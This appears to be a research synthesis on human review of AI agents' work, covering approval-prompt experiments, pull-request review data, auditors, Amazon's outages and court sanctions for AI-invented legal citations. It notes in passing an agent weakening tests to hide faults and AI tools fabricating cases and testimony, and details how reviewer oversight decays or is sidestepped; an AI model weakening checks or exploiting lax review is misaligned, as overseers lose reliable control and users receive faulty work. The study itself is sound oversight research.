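| Change | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ten prompts instead of 18 | Yan | People blocked 54% of unrequested actions instead of 60% |
| Rules that users set in advance | Yan | About 20 percentage points fewer blocked than with approval of every action |
| Task requirements and the agent's assumptions on screen | *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* | Faster error-finding, no meaningful change in accuracy |
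| Showing reviewers their earlier results | Dissanayake and colleagues | Detection rose from 28% to 51% |
| A visible failure just before a silent one | Dissanayake and colleagues | 50% detection, or 9% with a correct task in between |

Showing participants fewer prompts did not help them catch more unrequested actions in Yan's experiment. An automated reviewer handled eight harmless actions and passed the other ten to the participant, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with eight seconds when they had to review all 18 actions, yet they blocked slightly fewer unrequested actions, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Cutting prompts from hundreds to ten might help more than cutting them from 18, but the gain would probably be modest, judging by the early-session figure of 17% in Anthropic's study.

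Rules set in advance did worse, mainly because participants avoided deciding in advance. For each type of action, they could allow it, forbid it or have the assistant ask first, and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the assistant asked, they approved two-thirds of the actions they hadn't requested. Yan assigned some later participants only to this group, so the comparison is not fully randomized. Participants felt about equally in control under all three designs, so a vendor could sell the weakest one without complaints from users.

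Putting relevant information beside the output saves reviewers time, but may not help them catch more errors. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a screen that listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. People found errors faster and were more confident, but they were no more accurate. A buyer could reasonably pay for the time saved, but the extra confidence is a drawback if accuracy stays the same. The experiment did not test links from a claim to its source, which give the reviewer something more definite to check.

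Feedback looks more promising. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their first three solutions had performed before they started the next three, and detection of silent defects rose by 24 percentage points. Every participant received this feedback, so part of the gain may have come from practice.

A visible failure had a briefer effect. Participants caught 12 of the 24 silent defects that immediately followed a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. With so few cases, the size of the drop is uncertain, but such a short effect would limit any scheme that uses known test errors to keep reviewers alert. If planted errors made up 5% of the work and made reviewers more alert only for the next item, average detection would rise from 9% to about 11%. The bonuses in Yin and colleagues' scheme might have a longer effect.

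Longer reviews are associated with better detection, but it is unclear which causes which. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Fixing a defect takes time, so some of the extra five minutes came after the discovery. None of these experiments randomly assigned some reviewers more time than others, which would be the obvious way to test whether a minimum review time improves detection.

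The evidence for fewer, larger decisions is mostly about what users prefer. In the interviews for *When Should Users Check?* (2025), seven of eight participants disliked an agent that asked for confirmation only at the end, and one would rather have done the job alone than check every step. They might prefer a few checkpoints in the middle. The high rejection rate for plans also supports fewer, larger decisions, but nobody has planted errors in both plans and single commands to compare how many errors people catch in each.

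### Dropping, redesigning or keeping review

A buyer who reads these results might drop human review, redesign it or keep it for legal protection. The experiments are most useful for deciding whether to drop it, because they show when a review prompt is unlikely to be worth the time it takes.

If one in 10,000 of a company's commands would cause $10,000 of damage, the average damage is $1 per command. If an employee costs $60 an hour, spending five seconds on a prompt costs about 8 cents. At the testers' average catch rate, the prompt prevents about 14 cents of damage, which is more than it costs. It prevents only 5 cents at the catch rate after 50 prompts, and about half a cent as a second check behind auto mode. The company would benefit from replacing most of its prompts with an automated reviewer, provided that false alarms are rare.

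Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that vendors tell users to double-check the output but give them almost no means to do it well. On that view, a low catch rate is a product fault that better tools could correct. The experiments only partly support the case for redesign, because the improved screen did not raise accuracy and the feedback result needs a comparison group.

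A company might keep an approval step because it expects a named reviewer to help its defence after an accident, because it has a regulator to satisfy, or because it believes its own engineers take more care with live systems than hired testers do in a test environment. Purchase orders would not show which reason applied, and the experiments cannot show it either, because their participants were reviewers rather than buyers. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves, which is sensible if people look harder when more is at stake.

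A vendor could learn more about why customers want approval steps by measuring catch rates at a group of customers, telling a random half their results, and tracking whether they change the steps. Customers who wanted fewer errors would probably change or drop the steps if the results were poor. Those who wanted legal cover would have less reason to change anything. Courts and mock-jury studies would have to determine how much a reviewer's approval protects a company, but published catch rates could make it harder to argue that clicking "approve" was reasonable care.

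## Company rules and repository data on reviewing AI-written code

Many companies required human review of pull requests long before AI agents existed. Now that agents write much of the code, it matters whether companies want reviewers to read it carefully or only want a record that someone approved it.

### The path of a pull request

Suppose a payments company asks an agent to change how its software rounds currency amounts. The agent edits a branch, which is a separate copy of the code, and opens a pull request to merge it into the main version. The main version is usually a protected branch, so the hosting service blocks direct edits and allows a merge only if the pull request meets certain conditions, typically that automated tests pass and one or two reviewers approve. Changes to sensitive files may also need approval from the team that owns them. If someone adds code after the pull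 request is approved, the service can cancel the approval and require a new one.

GitHub, the largest code-hosting service, doesn't let people approve their own pull requests. A developer could get around this rule by giving an agent a task and then approving the result as if a colleague had written it. When GitHub launched its Copilot coding agent in May 2025, it prevented this by barring the developer who assigned the task from approving the pull request.

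*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) distinguishes an advisory review, which can record a rejection while the change goes ahead, from an effective gate, which blocks rejected changes. A company can find out which one it has by rejecting a harmless change and then trying to merge it.

### What auditors check

The US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires listed companies to assess their controls over financial reporting. A programmer who could change the billing system without anyone else's approval could falsify revenue, so auditors want one person to write a change and another to approve it. Under the criteria for SOC 2 reports, a company should similarly test, approve and document changes to its software. Neither the Act nor the criteria require pull requests, but a pull request records the author, the approver, the test results and the times.

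An auditor might pick 25 changes from the past year and check that someone other than the author approved each one before release. An approval that took two seconds would pass this check as easily as a careful one. Auditors therefore create steady demand for a second reviewer and a record of the approval, but much less demand for careful review.

SOC 2 also lets a company design its own controls. If its written policy allowed an automated reviewer to approve spelling corrections, the auditor would mainly ask whether the policy was reasonable and whether the company had followed it.

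### How often people review agents' pull requests

Most of the data come from public GitHub projects, few of which have auditors, so the data are better evidence of what engineers choose to do than of what companies do under audit.

Projects merge many pull requests from AI agents, but they merge a larger share of those from humans. *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) cites an earlier study in which projects eventually merged more than 80% of pull requests made with Claude Code. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) reports that this was below the rate for human pull requests from the same authors and projects. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026) fitted statistical models to 40,214 pull requests and found that the submitter's attributes mattered most to whether a project merged the work, for both humans and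 agents.

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) counted the visible reviews on 33,596 pull requests by AI agents, merged or not, in projects with at least 100 stars (GitHub's version of bookmarks). No review appeared on 61.4%, only AI reviewers commented on 22.7%, and a person visibly took part in 15.9%. But in projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30.1% of the agents' and 30.8% of the humans', so low human participation isn't unique to AI-written code.

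In those projects, 26% of human comments on agent pull requests were instructions to an AI, such as telling it to fix a failed test, compared with 2% on human pull requests.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period, using the full pull request history of 2,860 projects up to February 2026. In mid-2025, more than half of merged agent pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share was about 12%, close to the 14% for human pull requests. The median time to merge an agent's pull request rose from roughly 20 minutes to between two and three hours, while the median for human pull requests rose from about five hours to eight.

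Much of this review came from the developer who had used the agent:

| People who took part in the review | Agent pull requests | Human pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who used the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

The table's figures for no review are higher than February's because the table gives each project equal weight and includes the early months. Someone other than the author took part in about 25% of agent pull requests and 48% of human ones. A developer who checks an agent's work is an independent reviewer if the agent counts as the author, but is checking their own work if the agent is only a tool. An auditor would probably treat the agent as a tool, because otherwise the same person could request a fraudulent change and approve it.

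### What a recorded approval leaves out

An approval shows who approved the code, when, and which version, but not which files the person opened or whether they understood the change. Duma and colleagues couldn't distinguish a silent approval from no review, so they counted every pull request without comments as unreviewed. This method missed careful reviews that left no comments and counted an "LGTM" ("looks good to me") typed without reading the code as a review.

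*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents, with 11,429 reviews in total over seven months. Between the first and last tenth of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 27.9% to 42.4%, and the average number of comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79. The approval rate for human pull requests in the same projects did not rise.

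Yu and colleagues think the reviewers became less attentive, but they did not measure code quality. If the agents improved, more approvals and fewer comments would be the right response. The wording of the comments does little to settle this because the comments are so short. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found a median length of 11 words, and about a quarter of the comments had five words or fewer.

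These findings are compatible with the rise in review coverage that Agarwal and colleagues found, because more pull requests can get a review while each review becomes less thorough. A company that tracked only approvals would see its coverage improve but wouldn't notice if reviews became less thorough.

### Defects after the merge

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, found that merged pull requests from AI agents needed later fixes more often than those from humans. This suggests that review does not work equally well for both kinds of code. The researchers looked for later pull requests that fixed a problem introduced by an earlier one. They used an AI judge, checked against human labels, to pick out the real fixes from a much larger set of possible ones. Of the 4,505 merged agent pull requests they could follow for 30 days, 4.5% needed a confirmed fix.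 Within the same projects and period, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent pull requests as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

Xia and Miller tracked individual lines of code in 182 projects for about a year. People and agents changed or removed agent-written lines at about the same overall rate as human-written ones, but the rate of corrective changes, such as bug fixes, was 46% higher for agent-written lines. Across projects, each additional 10 percentage points of unreviewed merges was associated with about 6% more maintenance of agent code. Review may have prevented some of the problems, but projects that skip review may also be careless in other ways.

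The size of the gap depends heavily on method. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, re-ran five published designs, including both of these, on 854,139 lines from 215 projects. Changing a single measurement choice altered each result. Xia and Miller's finding on corrective changes depended on how the software identified bug fixes. Simple keyword rules agreed poorly with human judgement, while AI classifiers agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

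It is therefore uncertain how much worse agent code is after merging, but approval clearly does not guarantee quality. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) reports a similar conclusion from automated quality checks on 1,210 merged bug fixes written by agents.

### Amazon's extra reviewers

In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon would require senior engineers to sign off on AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues, after a series of outages on its shopping site. *‘Proceed with caution’* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon told Fortune it had no such requirement. Amazon also publicly denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers using AI tools. It said that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool, which had drawn bad advice from an outdated internal wiki, and that none involved AI-written code.

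Other reports suggest that Amazon did tighten review. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes internal documents promising "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of the retail site. An early draft reportedly listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in the incidents, but someone deleted the reference before the meeting. NDTV, citing Business Insider, reports that for 90 days engineers working on about 335 critical systems needed two reviewers and had to document their changes.

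Amazon's denial and these reports can both be true if the two-reviewer rule covered every change to those systems, whether or not an engineer had used AI. Whether Amazon requires senior sign-off specifically for AI-assisted code is therefore unconfirmed.

The reported losses would justify a rule that covers all changes. According to NDTV, Amazon lost 6.3 million orders in the outage on 5 March, which followed a change that had skipped the formal approval process. If Amazon lost $1 in profit on each order, that money would have paid for 63,000 hours of review at $100 an hour.

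Amazon's cloud division had made a similar decision after an outage in December 2025, requiring peer review for access to live systems. Amazon blamed the outage on misconfigured access controls rather than AI. Neither decision seems to have come from customer demand, and Amazon says no customer asked about the December outage.

### Human owners and AI reviewers

Open-source projects usually have no paying customers or auditors, yet some require a person to take responsibility for AI-written code. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of the 1,000 projects with the most stars on GitHub, which found that 118 had AI policies. Of these, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions, 51% required contributors to disclose AI use and 74% required human involvement. So about 9% of the 1,000 projects had a written rule requiring a person to be involved.

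*Who Pays the Review Cost?* also surveyed 239 people with code review experience in 31 countries. Respondents did not reject AI-written pull requests outright, but wanted a limited scope, a reason for the change, evidence beyond the automated tests, and someone who would answer questions and maintain the code. Without these, the reviewer has to do work the contributor skipped. These are stated preferences, but the policies suggest that some maintainers feel strongly enough to refuse contributions.

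At the other extreme, a company could let an AI reviewer approve low-risk changes alone, such as edits to documentation, and require a person to review anything that touches payments. Open-source projects already seem to sort agents' work by risk. Among projects that merged some work without human review, Agarwal and colleagues found that 69% of agents' test changes went unreviewed, compared with 41% of code reorganisations and 25% of bug fixes.

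Saving review effort on tests is questionable, because an agent that weakens a test can hide a fault in the code. The rates also don't measure how often an AI reviewer approved the change instead. Amazon appears to be planning more automation, since it described the extra human review as temporary in the internal document and promised longer-term safeguards based on fixed rules and AI agents.

### Building software without reading the code

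Ferris and Bonilla (2026), in *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software*, examined a healthcare practice's platform for scheduling, payroll and note-taking. The operator, who had no formal training in software engineering, built the platform with Claude Code. Ferris and Bonilla interviewed the operator twice and studied six months of project records.

The operator could not usefully read the code, so they controlled the work at other points. They described each feature and approved a plan before the agent wrote anything. The change then had to pass automated tests and a review by a second agent that had not seen the first one's conversation. Next, the operator tried the feature on a private copy of the platform and decided whether to release it. The coding agents never had access to production data.

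The operator also tested the tests, by deliberately recreating a fault and confirming that the relevant test failed. Trying features on the private copy worked well for things the operator could see, such as whether a page behaved correctly. The worst problems were in the background:

| What went wrong | What the operator needed |
|---|---|
| Monitors confirmed steps in the backup process, but not that a usable backup existed | A check of the result itself |
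| An audit stopped running without raising an alarm | Proof that each check had run |
| A report left missing checks out of its pass rate | A count that included missing results |
| A monitor mistook a long job for a failure and kept trying to repair it | Limits on what a monitor could do by itself |

The third problem could easily mislead a buyer. If 20 of 100 checks never run and 78 of the other 80 pass, the report shows a pass rate of 97.5%, although only 78 of the 100 checks passed.

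Ferris and Bonilla compared the platform's checks with four outside security standards and found that the checks covered 69 of 84 items. This doesn't prove the platform was secure, and the study had no comparison group to show whether the method led to fewer defects. The agents that wrote and reviewed the code came from the same model family, so they may have missed the same problems. The operator stopped reading code but continued to approve the plan and the release, which suggests that demand for a few important approval steps can continue after line-by-line review ends.

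### Machine-checked proofs

A proof can replace some code reading and provide much greater certainty. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs. Such work used to be extremely labor-intensive. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

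A computer checks each step of the proof, so a person only has to review the statement it proves, including its assumptions. One of the new proofs shows that certain test programs cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs or show that the programs do what their users want. In the payments example, a proof could show that the software always rounds to the nearest cent, but someone would still have to decide whether the law requires it to round down.

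### Who keeps code review in place

Engineers' own interests seem to be the main reason people still review agents' code. By early 2026, open-source projects gave some human review to nearly nine in ten merged agent pull requests. Few of these projects had a customer or auditor to satisfy, but their maintainers have to deal with the defects they let in. Amazon had a similar reason to add reviewers, since it loses orders when its site fails.

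Auditors probably do more to keep a second person involved. Without them, many developers check their agent's work alone. Buyers indirectly support the requirement for a second reviewer when they ask for a SOC 2 report, but there is little sign that they ask how carefully anyone reads the code.

For vendors of coding agents, meeting this demand is more a condition of sale than a source of revenue. Companies already get protected branches and required reviewers from their code-hosting service, so they have little reason to pay an agent vendor for these controls, but they may well refuse to buy an agent that bypasses them.

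A large company could measure the auditors' influence on code review by comparing projects that feed into its financial reports, which must follow the auditors' rules, with internal tools that are exempt. If second reviewers disappeared from the internal tools as agents took over the coding, but stayed on the audited systems, the audit would be the likely reason. The company could plant defects in the audited systems' code to test whether those reviewers were catching anything.

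## Court sanctions and citation checking in legal AI tools

A lawyer who signs a faulty court filing answers to a judge, who can fine the lawyer or even decide the case against the client, whereas a programmer who approves faulty code answers to an employer. Law is therefore a good place to check whether professional accountability creates a market for verification features.

### What a signature promises

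In US federal courts, the duty to check citations comes mainly from Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure. Anyone who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims rest on existing law or a serious argument for changing it. The rule covers people who represent themselves as well as lawyers, and a law firm normally shares responsibility for what its lawyers sign. *Checking For AI Errors Is Now A Two-Way Street* (Barago, 2026) reports that in March 2026 a federal court in Arizona said this duty requires lawyers to read the cases they cite, rely on legitimate authority and review their subordinates' work before filing it.

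The American Bar Association applied lawyers' existing duties to generative AI in Formal Opinion 512 of July 2024, which is influential but not binding. According to Vaquill, a legal data company, the opinion says that how much checking is needed depends on the tool and the task, and that managers should set clear policies on AI use. The opinion doesn't require any particular software, so a firm could comply by having a junior lawyer read every cited case.

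Some courts want explicit verification of citations. In late May 2026, Florida's Supreme Court amended the state's court rules to require filings to include verification that cited legal authorities exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court based in New Orleans, considered an AI certification rule but decided against it.

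The best-known case is *Mata v. Avianca*. Lawyers suing an airline over a passenger's injury had limited access to federal cases through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT. Their filing cited at least six cases that did not exist, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers stood by them and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also invented. In June 2023 the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to their client and to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

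### What the case database counts

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, started the database in April 2025. It listed 2,184 cases on 10 October 2026, including 1,492 in the United States. By 23 November the total had reached 2,334 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*).

Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court discussed AI use more than in passing and found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. In a few entries, the court did not confirm that AI was used. Many entries record only a warning, so the total is not a count of sanctions. The database also leaves out fake citations that nobody noticed or that no court wrote about.

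The database can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain errors, because nobody knows how many such filings there are. *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings*, from Clio, which sells software to law firms, compares an earlier count with all US cases filed since the start of 2023 and finds about one documented case in 41,000. Many of those lawsuits will have involved little legal argument or no AI, so the risk for an AI-drafted brief could be much higher. Still, Charlotin told Robert that the number of cases was not large, all things considered.

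The number of cases may also be falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better models and tools. Use of AI seems to have grown over the same period. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a summer survey in which 96% of law firms' summer associates used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier.

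The fall could shrink as Charlotin adds more cases. Bloomberg Law's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported that the database held about 712 decisions in December 2025. Subtracting the 2026 quarters from the November 2026 total leaves 944 cases from before 2026, so Charlotin seems to have found about 230 of them after 2025 was nearly over. If the third quarter of 2026 eventually grew by a similar proportion, it would exceed the first quarter's current figure. The first quarter may grow too, but Charlotin has had longer to find its cases.

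### From a training course to a lost case

The mildest penalties involve little or no money. In May 2026 a federal judge in Maine ordered a lawyer to take a course on generative AI and set up clear firm procedures to prevent further errors, according to Bloomberg Law's *Lawyer Who Misused AI Issued Non-Monetary Sanctions by Judge* (2026). The following month, a New York appeals court fined a lawyer $8,000 and his or her firm $2,500, as Mealey's *AI-Fake Cites Net New York Attorney, Firm $10,500 In Sanctions* (2026) reports.

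Vaquill and Barago describe several cases in which the lawyers' conduct after the error also counted against them:

| Case | Penalty | Conduct that counted against the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| *Fletcher v. Experian*, 2026 | $2,500 | Was not forthcoming with the court |
| *Lnu v. Blanche*, 2026 | $2,500 each and a six-month suspension from that court | Did not disclose AI use when correcting the filing |
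| *People v. Crabill*, 2023 | Suspension from practice, with 90 days served | Falsely blamed an intern |
| *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, 2025–2026 | $110,204 | Deleted fake cases but kept the claims they supported |
| *Flycatcher v. Affable*, 2026 | Default judgment against the client | Submitted more AI-generated errors and gave untrue answers |

In an apparent follow-up to *Flycatcher*, the judge ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered the AI use, according to Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*. Taking responsibility can help a lawyer avoid a fine. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third, a local lawyer who had received the brief at the last minute, took responsibility for its errors (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel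 Spared*).

Most lawyers in the database lost less than the lawyers in these examples. Of the 587 US entries involving lawyers that Vaquill counted, only 158 recorded a payment of more than $1, with a median of $3,000, and 116 recorded a professional sanction. Some of the payments covered the other side's legal fees rather than fines.

A typical fine gives a lawyer little financial reason to check citations. Suppose 1% of a lawyer's AI-assisted briefs would contain a fake case that someone catches. If each fine is $3,000, preventing those errors saves an average of $30 per brief. If the penalty were instead a 90-day suspension and $60,000 in lost fees, preventing them would save an average of $600 per brief. Personal liability therefore motivates checking mainly through the small chance of a severe penalty, which a busy lawyer may not think about.

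Some lawyers cite AI-invented cases again even after getting caught. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who promised not to cite another invented case, then cited one at the end of the next sentence. The state's supreme court sanctioned the lawyer in April 2026.

### Sullivan & Cromwell's apology

On 9 April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed papers containing AI-generated errors in a bankruptcy case, according to Legal Cheek's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises after AI hallucinations appear in court document*. The firm, one of the country's most prestigious, has more than 900 lawyers and had already taken precautions against such errors.

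Sullivan & Cromwell required its lawyers to complete two training modules before using generative AI and tracked completion, according to Legal IT Insider's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for hallucinated material in court filing*. In its office manual, the firm instructed them to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to Above the Law's *Sullivan & Cromwell Files Emergency ‘Please Don’t Sanction Us For All These AI Hallucinations’ Letter* (2026). The firm also had a separate process for reviewing legal citations.

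Opposing counsel at Boies Schiller Flexner found the errors. In a letter to the judge on 18 April, partner Andrew Dietderich apologised and admitted that the firm had not followed its AI policy when preparing the motion. The citation review had then missed the invented citations and other errors that seemed at least partly human. Dietderich did not say which AI tool the lawyers had used, according to Insurance Journal (2026).

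ABA Journal's *Elite Wall Street law firm apologizes for error-laden motion created by AI* reports that the firm listed roughly 40 corrections across the motion and related papers. The errors included wrong page and volume numbers, and quotations that did not appear in the cited cases. Some were clerical errors that the firm said did not involve AI.

The training and the citation review both depended on someone paying attention. Software that looked up each case and compared each quotation with the original would probably have caught many of the errors, whether an AI or a person had made them. It is unclear from the accounts of the letter whether anyone at the firm ran such a check.

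Above the Law instead concludes that nothing can replace several people checking printed cases line by line. But the firm already had a second human check, and it failed. Another reviewer might miss the same errors for the same reasons, whereas a database lookup isn't affected by fatigue or by trust that a colleague has read the case. Still, one failure doesn't prove that the firm's policy was useless, since it may have prevented errors in many other filings.

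Boies Schiller had an advantage because lawyers have a strong reason to look for mistakes in an opponent's work. According to Lat's *An AI Screw-Up By... Sullivan & Cromwell?*, the firm had submitted AI errors of its own in 2025 and later missed some in a co-counsel's filing.

### Four steps in checking a citation

Suppose an AI-drafted brief argues that an appeals court should defer to the trial judge's decision and supports this with a case and a quotation. A full check has four steps.

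The first step in checking a citation is to find out whether the case exists. A US citation usually gives a volume, a series of law reports and a page, so software can look it up in seconds. The software should also compare the case name, because an AI may attach an invented name to the citation of a real but unrelated case.

Next, the checker compares the quotation with the text of the decision. Software does this well, but it must allow for words the lawyer has properly omitted or changed in brackets.

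The third step is to run the case through a citator to see whether it is still good law. A warning needs interpretation, since a higher court may have reversed the decision on one issue but left the relevant one alone.

Finally, the checker reads the case to see whether it supports the sentence in the brief. Barago gives the example of a brief that cites a case to show that appeals judges should defer to the trial judge, when the court in that case decided the question afresh. The case could exist, be quoted exactly and still be good law, yet contradict the brief.

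CoCounsel, from Thomson Reuters, can draw on the company's Westlaw database, and Protégé works within LexisNexis's Lexis+. The table includes functions of the wider research services as well as the AI assistants:

| Step | Westlaw and CoCounsel | Lexis+ with Protégé | Independent tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the case exist? | Database lookup | Database lookup | CourtListener's free lookup |
| Is the quotation exact? | Quotation check in Quick Check | Quotation check in its Word add-in | Some products |
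| Is it still good law? | KeyCite citator | Shepard's citator | Free citator still in development |
| Does it support the sentence? | AI can help, but a lawyer must read the case | AI can help, but a lawyer must read the case | AI can help in some products, but a lawyer must read the case |

CourtListener belongs to the non-profit Free Law Project. Its web page checks one citation at a time, according to Hicks, but developers can use a separate service to check a whole brief against more than 18 million citations.

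The first three steps are the cheapest to automate, but the fourth, reading the cases, takes most of the time. If a brief has 40 citations and a lawyer needs ten minutes to read the relevant part of each case, the reading takes six hours and 40 minutes and costs $2,000 at $300 an hour. A verification feature that opened each case at the right passage and cut the time to four minutes would save $1,200 per brief. For a careful lawyer, that feature could be worth much more than a simple lookup, although a careless lawyer would benefit more from the lookup.

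### Errors that pass the automated checks

As models improve, their remaining errors may be harder for software to catch. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit observed that these errors now often take the form of false quotations or false statements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Advocate Magazine's *How AI introduces errors into your documents* warns that a KeyCite search will not catch a real case cited for the wrong point.

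A quotation check would have nothing to compare if a lawyer removed the quotation marks from invented quotations. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a Delaware lawyer who did this but left the false legal claims in the brief.

Citation checks don't verify facts. In a New Mexico murder appeal, ChatGPT invented police testimony, according to The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal*. To catch that, someone has to compare the brief with the trial record, which a case-law database may not contain.

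In 2024, LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free linked legal citations." That year, Stanford researchers tested AI research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, and later published the results in *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025). The tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time. The researchers counted both false answers and answers whose cited source did not support them, so an answer could link to a real case and still count as a hallucination.

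Most vendors have since dropped the claim that their tools never hallucinate, according to LLRX's *Tracking hallucination marketing claims from legal tech vendors*. The Stanford rates come from 2024 tools and are weak evidence about the current versions of CoCounsel and Protégé. Nobody seems to have published a comparable test of those versions, so it is hard for a law firm to decide how much checking their output needs.

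A newer test by Harvey, the legal AI vendor, covers AI-written briefs rather than research products. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments or relied on decisions that a court had set aside. A citator could catch the set-aside decisions, but a lawyer who knows the case is needed to catch the other two errors.

### Whether sanctions created the demand

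Lawyers were paying for citation checks long before generative AI. Shepard's dates from 1873, KeyCite from 1997, and Westlaw's quotation check from 2020. The need to check whether a case exists is newer, because lawyers rarely invented cases themselves.

Several products followed soon after *Mata*. LexisNexis was promoting the reliability of its AI citations by late 2023, and the Free Law Project launched its bulk citation checker in April 2024. That timing fits a response to sanctions, but also a response to ChatGPT, which came out seven months before the *Mata* ruling. Lawyers would have wanted to avoid fake cases even if judges had criticized them without imposing sanctions. Because the Free Law Project's tool is free, it shows that people needed a checker but doesn't show whether they would pay for one.

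Charlotin developed an automated reference checker, PelAIkan, from the database of court decisions, which is clearer evidence of a link. Court decisions also directly changed the research services. After the *Mata* judge attached a fake opinion to the ruling, Westlaw and Lexis briefly reproduced the fake opinion's text with working links to other fake cases, according to UNC Law Library. Both now warn readers when a real decision discusses fake ones. In June 2026, Lexis was introducing a new warning symbol and planned to add an explanation of each suspected fake.

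Judges have also created a reason to check the other side's work:

- In *Williams v. Honl*, an Oregon court ordered the lawyers responsible for AI errors to pay just over $8,000 towards the fees of the side that had found them.
- In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California lawyer's $10,000 fine went to the court because opposing counsel had not noticed the fake quotations.
- In *Dec v. Mullin*, the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court in Chicago, criticised opposing counsel for missing the errors, though less severely than the lawyer who made them.

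Lawyers may buy more citation-checking software to catch opponents' errors than to avoid fines. A lawyer who trusts their own research may see no need to check it, but will gladly pay for a tool that could embarrass an opponent. The same tool can then check the lawyer's own brief.

There is less evidence about what law firms demand when they buy AI tools. Lerner, who covers legal technology for Law360, reported that after the Stanford study, co-author Daniel Ho urged firms to use their purchasing power to make vendors publish benchmark results. His advice suggests that few firms were doing so at the time.

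During a sanctions hearing, a federal judge in Connecticut urged lawyers to resist clients who demand that they use AI for legal research, according to Law360's *Attys Urged To Challenge Clients Who Demand AI Research*. Clients who expect AI to lower their bills may be reluctant to pay for hours of citation checking, but they would still expect the citations to be correct. Firms therefore have good reason to buy tools that make checking faster.

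Vendors could measure the effect of Florida's new court requirement by comparing how often lawyers in Florida and a neighbouring state ran citation checks before and after the rule changed. If use rose only in Florida, the rule probably caused the increase. Sales figures would be less informative, because many firms already had access to a checker through their research subscription.

### Who gets caught, and with which tools

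Most of the lawyers caught submitting AI-tainted filings work alone or in small firms. Pfefferkorn, in *Who’s Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, studied 114 US cases involving lawyers, decided up to October 2025. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, 65 were solo practices, 51 had between two and 25 lawyers, and 11 were larger firms.

Small practices also make up much of the US legal profession, so these figures don't prove that their lawyers make more errors per filing. Large firms may handle more work that never reaches a court, and may have more people to catch errors before filing. But AI-generated errors still get into their filings. Besides Sullivan & Cromwell, the established Delaware firm Richards, Layton & Finger has tried to avoid sanctions over such errors, according to Law360's *Richards Layton Under Fire Amid Bid To Avoid AI Sanctions*.

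Court decisions usually don't identify the AI tool. In Vaquill's count of the October 2026 data, 117 of the 587 US lawyer entries name one. About 57 of these mention ChatGPT or another GPT model, 14 mention Claude, and roughly 30 to 40 mention a product sold to lawyers, such as CoCounsel, Westlaw or Lexis.

Buying a specialist tool doesn't remove the need to check its output. In *United States v. Farris*, an April 2026 appeals ruling, a lawyer admitted using CoCounsel, and the court warned that errors remain a risk even with tools from trusted legal vendors. However, some lawyers may be blaming the product to protect themselves. Law360's *Attorneys Blame Legal AI Vendors As Hallucinations Increase* reports that lawyers increasingly name the tools they hold responsible. That publicity could push vendors to improve their checks even if no buyer asks for better ones.

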